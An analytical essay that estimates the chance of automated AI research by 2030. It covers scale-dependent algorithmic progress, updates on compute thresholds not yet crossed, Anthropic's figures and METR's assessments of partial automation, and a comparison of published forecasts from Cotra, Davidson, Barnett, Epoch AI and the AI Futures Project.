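An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* models a developer who trains the same kind of MoE Transformer with 4.2 times more compute each year and never changes the algorithm. An observer would still measure algorithmic progress of about 63% a year by comparing these models with LSTMs, but would measure none by comparing them with dense Transformers, assuming the MoE gain is a constant 2x.

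To match a new method trained with F FLOP, the old method would need compute proportional to F^(b/a). For Transformers and LSTMs, b/a is about 1.39, so each additional OOM of physical compute used to train a Transformer adds about 1.39 OOMs of LSTM-effective compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about a model of competition between developers, where improving the exponent is equivalent to multiplying the growth rate of investment.

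The formula E(t) = log₁₀ C(t) + G(t) treats hardware and algorithms as separate terms. With scale-dependent methods, G also depends on C, so the second term becomes G(t, C). If physical compute grows fourfold in a year, or 0.6 OOMs, LSTM-effective compute grows by more than 0.8 OOMs even without new algorithms. A forecaster who adds a historical rate of algorithmic progress to hardware growth is assuming that this interaction between compute and algorithms will continue.

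The correction needed depends on the reference algorithms. On the fitted slopes, a Transformer run of 10^29 FLOP is equivalent to an LSTM run of about 10^35 FLOP, a gain of 6 OOMs. None of that gain counts towards a requirement stated in 2020, 2022 or 2023 algorithms, because the leading language models of those years were already Transformers. Adding it would count the same innovation twice, and the error would be larger than the difference between 3x and 10x a year over four years.

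The Chinchilla correction can count towards a requirement stated in 2020 algorithms only if the estimate assumed Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and data. Cotra's estimate didn't, because her data requirement grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan's rule implies a power of about 0.37. A requirement stated in 2023 algorithms already includes the correction.

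### What a 2030 run would be worth

Gundlach's team makes no forecast for 2030, so the table is an inference from its finding. It assumes a run of 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030 and a compute requirement with a median of 10^34 FLOP, using the algorithms of early 2022, and a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. It compares algorithmic gains at a constant yearly rate with gains built up from specific innovations since the reference year.

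| Algorithmic gain since 2022 | Multiplier | Effective compute | Reachable mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year for eight years | 6,600x | 10^32.8 | 35% |
| MoE only, constant gain | 2x | 10^29.3 | 6% |
| MoE only, growing with scale | 35x | 10^30.5 | 12% |
| Scale-dependent MoE, 10x for reasoning models, 3x for data | 1,050x | 10^32.0 | 25% |

The two middle rows are too low as forecasts because they rely only on the small-scale experiments and leave out improvements that developers have already made. The last row is more reasonable and comes within an OOM of the constant rate. It leaves out anything researchers discover between 2026 and 2030. On the other hand, its three gains may overlap, as the components in the ablations did, and nobody knows whether the 10x for reasoning models is the same at 10^29 FLOP.

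A rate of 3x a year could therefore be about right for 2030, but the record from 2012 to 2023 does not establish it. Most of the gains in that period came from one change of architecture that the reference algorithms already include, so a forecaster needs evidence from after the reference year. The GPT-2 comparison and the gains from reasoning models are better evidence than a trend that begins with LSTMs.

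If effective compute is measured relative to 2026 algorithms, the correction for MoE nearly disappears, because leading developers already use MoE and the reference includes its gain. Even against dense models, the gain would grow by only 1.6x, or 0.2 OOMs, as compute rose from 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP. An OOM of physical compute would then be worth about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute, rather than the 1.39 from the LSTM comparison, so an error in the hardware projection would be magnified only slightly.

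### Slower progress, or new gains at larger scales

Forethought considers what scale-dependent gains imply if training compute stays fixed, and finds an argument in each direction. The first is that algorithmic progress would be slower than the usual estimates suggest. Using figures from an earlier version, Forethought compares the 21,400x gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, with the 155x gain over the same years at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, so if the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute would be about half as fast.

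The 13-month doubling time applies to one particular scale and would differ at another. Most of the 155x gain also comes from replacing LSTMs, which can't happen again. According to the same version, innovations that help equally at every scale contributed about 2.5x over those eight years, or one doubling every six years. That rate is almost certainly too slow, given the evidence from GPT-2, but it shows that progress could be slower than one doubling every 13 months.

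The second argument is that larger runs make new methods available. If each range of compute has its own useful algorithms, a modest supply at past scales is weak evidence about the supply at future ones. Forethought suggests that researchers with 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that were out of reach at 10^27. Such methods would also be easier to notice because they would beat well-tuned older methods by a larger margin, just as even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

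Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may already be an example. Forethought thinks it probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years, and that it likely works better at scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. But nobody has measured f(C) for this method, and doing so would be hard because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those used in training.

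How quickly researchers find scale-dependent methods depends partly on whether small experiments can reveal them. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, that having a lot of compute is a major research advantage because some of the best methods look useless in small models. He reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford a frontier run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to detect many of these effects. If he is right, the compute available for experiments matters as well as the size of the final run.

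The first argument is supported by data, while the second is mainly a reason to expect surprises. The second is also limited for 2030 because the largest run would grow by only about two OOMs from its 2026 level. If someone invented a method that only equaled today's at 10^27 FLOP but had the same advantage in slope that Transformers have over LSTMs, it would give a gain of about 6x at 10^29 FLOP, which is what a steady 3x a year produces in 20 months.

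## Updating on a threshold not yet crossed

A bell curve for the compute needed to automate AI research usually puts some probability on amounts that developers have already used. No company has automated its AI research, so a forecaster has to remove that probability before estimating the chance that developers reach the requirement by 2030. Removing it lowers the estimate, often by only a few percentage points, but by much more when the curve is wide and its median is not far above the compute used in today's training runs.

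### Removing the compute that wasn't enough

Let F(t) be the reachable mass in year t. If nobody has crossed the threshold yet, the requirement can't be in the F(now) part of the curve. The rest adds up to 1 − F(now), so the forecaster divides by that to make the probabilities add up to 1 again. The chance of crossing the threshold by 2030 is then

(F(2030) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

Here is an example with illustrative inputs. The median requirement is 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and the standard deviation is 3 orders of magnitude, as in Barnett's distribution. Algorithms improve 3x a year. The largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP now, three years after 2023, and 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, seven years after 2023.

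| | Now | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (base-10 log) | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| Algorithmic gain since 2023 (OOMs) | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Effective compute (base-10 log) | 28.1 | 32.6 |
| Standard deviations from the median | −1.29 | 0.21 |
| Share of the distribution below | 10% | 58% |

The updated probability of crossing the threshold by 2030 is (0.584 − 0.099) / (1 − 0.099), or about 54%, down from 58%. The probability of crossing between now and 2030 rises from 49% to 54%, because the update rules out an earlier crossing. The median requirement rises slightly, to about 10^32.4 FLOP. With the slightly different hardware figures used earlier, 10^27 FLOP now and 10^29 at the start of 2030, the update removes 12% of the original probability, and the 2030 figure falls from 55% to 48%.

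The next table keeps the compute figures from the example and changes the distribution.

| Median | Standard deviation (OOMs) | Removed | 2030 before the update | 2030 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3 | 27% | 81% | 74% |
| 10^30 | 5 | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| 10^32 | 3 | 10% | 58% | 54% |
| 10^32 | 5 | 22% | 55% | 42% |
| 10^36 | 3 | 0.4% | 13% | 13% |
| 10^36 | 5 | 6% | 25% | 20% |

This slightly weakens the argument from ignorance, because some of the probability that a wide curve seems to add for the near future falls on amounts of compute that have already proved insufficient. If the median is 10^36, widening the curve from 3 OOMs to 5 adds 12 percentage points to the 2030 figure before the update but fewer than 8 after it.

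Each failure also makes it slightly more likely that no amount of compute will make the current approach work. If that probability starts at 10%, it ends at 11%.

Cutting the curve at today's physical compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, removes too little of it, only 4%, because it ignores three years of better algorithms. It is also a mistake to cut a curve that already takes the failure into account. The 2025 update of Davidson's model starts from the best systems of late 2024 and adds a distance to full automation, so its requirement lies above those systems by construction. Fitting a bell curve to such an estimate and then cutting off the lower end would count the same evidence twice.

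### How Cotra and Epoch AI made the adjustment

Simply cutting off the distribution at today's compute rules out requirements just below that level but doesn't lower the probability of those just above it. Cotra and Epoch AI both used less abrupt cutoffs.

Cotra's reference point was AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, which cost only around $1 million. She thought AI companies would have paid far more if they had expected a large profit. She therefore treated the absence of a transformative model as evidence that even some untried amounts of compute would be insufficient, so her cut extends beyond AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP. From there it shrinks evenly on a logarithmic scale, reaching zero at 10^27 FLOP.

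She calls this an "efficient markets" argument. It counts most against her lifetime anchor, which gave a large probability that someone could have bought a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. She would have expected investors to price AI much higher if that purchase had been possible, though she doesn't claim that markets are always efficient. An anchor also becomes less credible as a whole when the cut removes part of its distribution. The lifetime anchor lost 30% of its distribution, which by itself would divide its weight by 1.4 relative to an anchor that lost nothing, though Cotra describes the update as almost a factor of 2.

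In 2023 Epoch AI treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more frequent as training runs grow. If C is the compute of the current runs and R is now the requirement itself in FLOP, not its logarithm, the expected number of arrivals a year is

(C / R)^0.3

The expected rate is one arrival a year when the field trains at exactly the required scale, and one every four years when it trains 2 OOMs below that. The chance of seeing no arrivals is e^(−x), where x is the number expected over the whole period. Epoch AI counted eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one at 10^25. If the requirement were 10^25 FLOP, these would add 0.03, 0.50 and 1 expected arrivals, for a total of 1.53, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.53), or about 0.22. The update therefore reduces the probability of a 10^25 FLOP requirement to 22% of its original value,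 before rescaling.

The table compares the three rules by how much of the original probability they keep.

| Requirement, compared with the largest run counted | Simple cut | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs below | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 2 OOMs above | 100% | 50% | 68% |
| 4 OOMs above | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Epoch AI's rule can lower a forecast by more than the simple cut does, even though it looks gentler. Applied to the illustrative example, with one generation of runs a year, it removes about a quarter of the probability and lowers the 2030 figure from 58% to about 45%. Most of the extra probability it removes is at requirements above today's compute. The exponent of 0.3 affects the size of this drop, although Epoch AI says it merely determines how smooth the update is. A much larger exponent would turn the rule into the simple cut and give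 54% again.

### When methods lag behind compute

All three rules assume that developers have had a fair chance to use the compute, which is doubtful for the newest runs. Cotra and Davidson both define the requirement as the amount that would be enough after researchers had spent two to five years learning to use it. Researchers haven't had that long with a run that finished a few months ago. They may also lack the right training data or practice environments, both of which Cotra assumes they have.

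A forecaster could remove only half of the probability below today's compute. In the example, this gives 56% for 2030, compared with 54% for removing all of it and 58% for removing none, so the choice makes little difference there.

But if a lag explains the failures so far, it should also delay future successes. Suppose researchers always need a year to learn how to use a new amount of compute. Effective compute in the example grows about 13-fold a year, so researchers have properly tried 1.1 OOMs less than they have available, both now and in 2030. The cut then removes only 5%, but the chance of automation by 2030 still falls to 41%. With a two-year lag, it falls to 28%. Someone who thinks methods are behind hardware should therefore usually assign a lower chance to automation by 2030, unless they expect the methods to catch up.

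Secrecy creates the opposite problem. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If developers' best private models represent 1 OOM more effective compute than the public record suggests, the cut in the example removes 17% and the 2030 figure falls to 50%. But that step is valid only if someone knows that the private models haven't automated AI research either.

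### Two readings of partial automation

The formula uses only the fact that nobody has crossed the threshold. But AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, and forecasters disagree about how much evidence that adds.

On an all-or-nothing reading, partial automation adds very little evidence about the compute needed for full automation. Full automation needs some ability that present systems lack, and success at other tasks doesn't show how much compute that ability will take. Because today's systems have fallen short, the forecaster trims the low end of the compute range but makes no other update. The estimate in the example stays at 54% whether AI does 5% or 60% of the work.

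If automation instead rises steadily with compute, the share of AI research that AI does today shows roughly how much of the effective FLOP gap is left. Adding the remaining gap to today's effective compute gives the requirement. Suppose a forecaster judges from current systems that full automation is 3 OOMs away, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, which puts the requirement at 10^31.1 FLOP. Combining this with her original estimate of 10^32, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives 10^31.4 with a standard deviation of 1.7 OOMs. After the cut, her probability for 2030 is 77%. If she had judged the remaining gap to be 6 OOMs, her probability would be 31%.

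So partial automation can be evidence against early success as well as for it. A forecaster who thinks automation rises steadily with compute, and finds that it has barely risen over several orders of magnitude, should assign a probability below 54%.

Cotra's argument from markets has some of both readings. She would have expected a company that came close to the threshold to have built either a transformative model or at least models with a massive economic impact. The second expectation makes sense only if progress is visible before the threshold is crossed.

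The all-or-nothing reading is also risky as a basis for judging safety. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

### How much of AI research AI did in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, but none was at AL5.

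To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them. If the rating model overrates Claude's abilities, the 26% figure is too high. If that bias stayed the same from February to August, the increase over those months would be more reliable than the figure itself.

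A forecaster who believes in steady automation will want to extend that rise. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, does so and gets nearly full automation, plausibly by the end of 2027. But with only two data points, the date depends on the choice of curve. A straight line reaches 100% in early 2028, and an S-shaped curve reaches 99% around June 2027. Even at 100%, Claude would be leading all the work under human supervision, which is still short of AI research without human researchers.

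The index also fits badly with an existing model of automation. On the curve Kwa uses for METR, going from 1% of tasks to 26% takes 2.3 to 6.5 OOMs of effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, developers gain about 0.6 OOMs in six months. If the index measured the same thing as Kwa's curve, the true curve would have to be several times steeper, and Claude would need only about 1 more OOM to lead 99% of the work, compared with Kwa's range of 3.7 to 10.3 OOMs.

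The more likely explanation is that the index measures something different from Kwa's share. Kwa's share depends on how much AI speeds up research, while Anthropic counts the tasks that Claude leads. Once AI collaborates on most tasks, a modest improvement can move many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, without bringing the hardest tasks much closer to automation. The rise from 1% to 26% is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, but a poor measure of how far AI still is from automating research.

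METR, an outside research group, checked some of this by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings in November 2026. It concluded that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic staff told METR that this comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously, as thezvi reports. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These findings, which also cover unreleased models, support making the cut.

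METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more, and found no bottleneck likely to stop capabilities from improving over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as more information came in. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other people can't properly check the reasoning.

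Figures from the company's own staff are harder to use. In informal polls and interviews, people with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR had warned in its earlier review that well-calibrated answers to questions like this are difficult to get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. The engineers also still direct and review what Claude writes.

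Whether AI has already crossed a threshold depends on which one a forecaster means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had passed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Neither claim means that AI can replace the researchers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has an AI researcher as a goal for March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" on it.

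For the work that AI now leads or shares, this evidence fits steady automation better than the all-or-nothing reading, which is a reason to go somewhat above 54% in the example. The evidence is much weaker for the contributions that AI can't yet make alone, which full automation requires. The AL5 share would be a more direct guide to those contributions than the 26%, but it has been zero so far, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

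## How much probability the published distributions place before 2030

Published probabilities of crossing one of the thresholds by 2030 range from about 2% to more than 50%. Some are direct outputs of a model that compares a compute requirement with projected compute. Others are a forecaster's judgement after accounting for factors the model leaves out.

Cotra's 2020 model placed about 8% of its probability before 2030, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Hadshar reran the model with growth rates from a forecasting tournament and got about 3%. Davidson's simulation appeared in a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Barnett gave his personal forecast in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, while Epoch AI's interactive Direct Approach model gives a much higher figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised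 their forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

An asterisk in the table marks an estimate from published medians and percentiles.

| Forecast | Kind | Threshold | Median requirement in FLOP (reference algorithms) | Spread (OOMs) | Growth in effective compute | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute only | Transformative model | 10^35 (2020) | About 4 | 0.4 OOMs a year | 8% |
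| Hadshar's rerun | Compute only | Transformative model | 10^35 (2020) | About 4 | 0.3 OOMs a year | 3% (1% to 6%) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Compute only | Transformative AI | 10^31.4 (2023) | About 5 | Past trends | 57% |
| Davidson | Compute and feedback | All R&D tasks | 10^36 (2022) | About 4 | 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs a year before feedback | 12%* |
| Davidson, aggressive | Compute and feedback | All cognitive tasks | 10^31 (2022) | – | Simulated | 28% |
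| Cotra, 2022 | Judgement | Transformative AI | – | – | – | 15% |
| Barnett, 2023 | Judgement | World output up 30% in a year, or a similar upheaval | 10^32 (2023) | 3 | Past trends, then delays | 2%, later 18% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Judgement | Automated Coder | From time horizons | – | Simulated | 30%* |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Judgement | Automated Coder | From time horizons | – | Simulated | 40%* |
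| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Judgement | Automated Coder | From time horizons | – | Simulated | About 50%* |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Judgement | Automated Coder | From time horizons | – | Simulated | Over 50%* |

Only Davidson's R&D row comes close to measuring automated AI research, and it also includes hardware R&D. An Automated Coder is easier to reach than automated AI research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031, a year later than his median for an Automated Coder.

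Epoch AI's 57% is the highest of the compute-only figures, and the model's developers don't present it as their overall view. The model put 10% on transformative AI arriving by 2025. Ruling out arrival by then lowers the 57% to 52%. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century. The model now gives 91% by 2100, so the same rescaling would raise the 57% to 63%.

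### Cotra's requirement with other growth rates

Hadshar's rerun used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. About 30 of the superforecasters answered questions on chip prices, the cost of the largest training run and progress in image recognition. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her requirement distribution unchanged.

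| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but much slower growth in spending. Hadshar found that the difference in spending growth affected the results most. The superforecasters' medians imply a largest run of only about 10^26 FLOP in 2030. At the 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar they expected in 2024, $35 million buys 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of growth at their rates multiplies that by about 4.5. In 2025, Grok 4 used around five times their 2030 figure. The 3% and the 6% at the top of the range are therefore out of date.

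With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their own median forecast was 3.75%, though for a threshold defined by economic growth.

Cotra's inputs imply a largest run of about 10^28 FLOP in 2030 and 1.2 OOMs of algorithmic gains since 2020. The simplified mixture of her anchors puts about 7% of the probability below that level of effective compute, close to the full model's 8%. The same mixture can show what happens when only the growth figures change:

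| Largest run in 2030 | Algorithmic gain a year since 2020 | Effective compute | Share of Cotra's requirement distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.3x | 10^29.2 | 7% |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.3x | 10^30.4 | 14% |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3x | 10^34.1 | 43% |

Someone who accepts all of Cotra's anchors and weights could therefore put several times more probability on early dates than she did. The 43% in the last row is probably too high, though, because Cotra capped the total algorithmic gain for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors at about 2 OOMs, and ten years at 3x a year adds 4.8 OOMs. Applying her cap to those two anchors lowers the figure to 35%.

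In 2022, Cotra moved her median forward from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability by 2030 to about 15%.

### What feedback adds in Davidson's simulation

In Davidson's simulation, AI can do all software and hardware R&D tasks by 2029.4 in the fastest 10% of draws, by 2032.4 in the fastest 20%, and by 2042.9 in half of them. Linear interpolation between the first two dates gives a probability of 12% by the start of 2030 and 15% by the end of that year. In 11% of draws, AI still can't automate the whole economy by 2100.

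Davidson gives a higher probability for 2030 than Cotra, even though his threshold is harder. Adding 1 OOM to every anchor in the simplified mixture, as he does for the harder threshold, would reduce Cotra's figure to about 4%. The rise from 4% to 12% comes from his additions to her framework. He includes more spending on the largest training run, faster research with help from partly capable AI, and the option of using large amounts of computing power to get more out of a weaker model, and he draws growth rates from distributions. With the same requirement distribution, the median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2053 in Cotra's framework and 2043 in his.

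Epoch AI reports that turning off the effects of partial automation in Davidson's default scenario, which isolates the feedback more cleanly, delays full automation from around 2040 to 2053. That 13-year delay overstates how much feedback matters for 2030, because AI has to automate a good deal of work before it can help much. In the simulation, AI has about a 24% chance of being able to do 20% of R&D tasks by the start of 2030, so in most runs the strongest feedback comes later.

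The simulation also leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and using it. This delay probably matters less for AI research than for the rest of the economy, since the developer is also the user, but omitting it makes the 12% figure slightly too high even if the simulation's other assumptions are correct.

### Why similar requirements gave 2% and 28%

Barnett's median compute requirement is only one order of magnitude above that of the aggressive version of Davidson's simulation. But Barnett originally gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030, while the simulation gives 28% for full automation. A commenter on the forum version of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* asked him why the two forecasts differed so much.

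The requirements differ by more than they seem to, which is part of the answer. Converting Barnett's figure from 2023 to 2022 algorithms doubles it, and moving from transformative AI to full automation adds Davidson's 1 OOM. These adjustments put his requirement at about 2 × 10^33 FLOP in the simulation's terms, 2.3 OOMs above the aggressive median. If the aggressive distribution had a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, raising its median by 2.3 OOMs would lower the 28% probability to about 9%.

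A low compute requirement also strengthens the feedback. When the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, developers can expand it quickly as AI becomes more useful. Davidson's median estimate is that AI takes 3 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he puts the chance that this takes less than 3 years at about 70% if the median requirement is 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36.

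Growth rates explain much less of the gap. Barnett put 10^33 FLOP into Davidson's model and got economic growth above 30% a year in about 2032. That is slightly earlier than the aggressive run's median of 2033.7 for full automation, although the two dates refer to different milestones and Barnett's comes from a single run. His biggest disagreement with the model was that it leaves out regulation, war, coordinated delay and the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

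On a bell curve centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, the lowest 2% lies below 10^25.8 FLOP, only about three times GPT-4's training compute. Barnett certainly expected more effective compute than that by 2030, so his compute estimate alone implies a probability higher than the 2% he gave. Most of the difference must come from delays and doubts about the model. He added about four years to the 2032 date because robots were still unimpressive. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive by 2038 if nothing went badly wrong, but his median was 2045 once he included every kind of delay.

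He also argued that the world had too few chips for a sudden transformation. In 2023 the world had less than $75 billion of AI hardware, equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s, which could perform at most 10^22 FLOP per second. If each AI worker needed 10^15 FLOP per second, as much as a human brain, this hardware could run at most 10 million of them, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. New chip factories take about three years to build.

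The commenter replied that 10 million workers would be a huge number for AI research, which employed at most 300,000 people and probably fewer than 100,000. The supply of chips has also grown, and the same calculation with the 16 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 gives 64 million workers. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that the world economy could grow by 30% a year before 2030, but not to doubt that AI could do AI research by then.

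The commenter also thought delays couldn't account for a 14-fold gap, because there was at least a 20% chance of no serious delay. Even if delays ruled out success in every other case, the probability would still be 20% of 28%, or 5.6%. Barnett agreed that he should have said 3% to 6%, and changed the published figure to 5% and later to 18%.

Barnett made that last increase without changing his estimate of the requirement, which stayed at 10^32 throughout. He explained that he had drawn his curve with an online tool whose sliders couldn't show a very low probability before 2027 followed by a rapid rise. He settled for a curve that put what he considered an unrealistically high probability on those early years. He had also become slightly more optimistic about hardware and thought a 10^30 FLOP run before 2030 more plausible than he had before, but he had become slightly more doubtful that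 transformative AI would arrive this century. So neither 2% nor 18% should carry much weight as a precise statement of his view.

The 28% estimate is based on the more relevant threshold for automated AI research, because a developer can automate its own research without robots or widespread adoption. The estimate should still be lowered somewhat to account for regulation and other disruptions, but by much less than Barnett's reduction.

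### Personal forecasts at the AI Futures Project

Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjust their model's results by hand and publish both versions. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moves his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data that it doesn't include. His adjusted 10th percentile is 2027.5, and his adjusted 90th is 2085, compared with 2062 in the model. Linear interpolation between the adjusted 10th percentile and median gives a 30% probability of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030.

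His adjustment has some support from experience. The team's previous model had put a similar coding milestone in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better estimate.

Kokotajlo pushed his model's dates back by one year, to a median of about the end of 2029, and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that nothing like general AI would exist even in 2050. His instinct was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model instead.

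By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount, which puts his around the end of 2030. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the time horizons of AI systems had been doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an Automated Coder has to be, and Lifland cited how well coding agents were doing in practice. In August the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence in them.

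Their earlier revisions had moved the forecast later. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the team's April 2025 model to December 2031 in its December 2025 model. About one of those five years came from new estimates of the settings, mostly about time horizons. Two years came from giving early AI assistance less effect on research, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute needed for experiments. Most of the change therefore came from better modelling, not new evidence about AI, which is a reason to keep these distributions wide.

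The choice of trend has a similar effect. With Kokotajlo's December settings, assuming a steady exponential trend in time horizons puts the Automated Coder in 2034, or in 2030 if horizons keep doubling every 4 months, as they have recently.

### Growth and requirement in the 2025 update

The 2025 update of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update*, changes both the growth rate of effective compute and the amount required. The table shows how each change affects the date of full automation.

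| | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth, 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Updated growth, 12x a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings full automation forward by 8 years at the original growth rate and by 6 at the updated one. Faster growth brings it forward by a little over 5 years with the high requirement and a little over 3 with the low one. Together, the two changes bring it forward by about 11 years. This is less than the 13-year sum of their separate effects because each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when growth is faster.

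At constant growth the difference would be larger. The requirement falls by 3.7 OOMs, which would take 9.3 years to cover at 2.5x a year and 3.4 years at 12x. In the model, the growth rate changes over time because spending slows as training runs take up more of the world's chips, and AI assistance speeds up research towards the end.

The estimated date for full automation falls before 2030 only with both the new growth figures and the new compute requirement. The new growth figures alone give late 2034, and the new requirement alone gives 2032. The growth figures rest on better evidence than the new requirement, which depends on the assumption that AI could automate 2.5% of AI R&D in late 2024.

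The late 2028 date comes from a single run of the model, so it doesn't give a probability. The update also describes an aggressive scenario that reaches full automation by the end of 2026 and a conservative one that reaches it around 2035 or 2036. The aggressive date now looks too early, since AI was doing none of Anthropic's R&D entirely alone in August 2026. The central dates published for other models are later than 2028. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings, and Kwa's model for METR reaches 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

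### One calculation with common inputs

Published forecasts differ in many ways at once, so it helps to hold most of the inputs fixed, starting from the illustrative example in the previous section. That example uses Barnett's distribution, with a median of 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. It sets the largest training run in 2030 at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* describes as likely to be possible.

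If algorithms improve 3x a year from 2023, 58% of the distribution is within reach by 2030. The table also includes two other rates and a median of 10^36.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Effective compute in 2030 | Median 10^32 | Median 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 10^30.1 | 26% | 2% |
| 3x | 10^32.6 | 58% | 13% |
| 10x | 10^36.3 | 92% | 54% |

These figures still include amounts of compute that have already proved insufficient.

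Starting from the 58%, the next table changes one input at a time across a range that published estimates support.

| Input | Range | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain a year | 1.3x to 10x | 26% to 92% |
| Median requirement | 10^36 down to 10^31 FLOP | 13% to 71% |
| Largest run in 2030 | 4 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 49% to 62% |
| Standard deviation | 7 down to 2 OOMs | 54% to 63% |

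The probability depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which compounds over seven years. Over that period, progress of 10x a year adds 6.2 OOMs more than 1.3x a year, while the median requirements differ by 5 OOMs and the training runs by only 1. But 1.3x a year is hard to defend for language models since 2023. If the plausible range is 3x to 10x a year, the probability runs from 58% to 92%, and the median requirement matters most.

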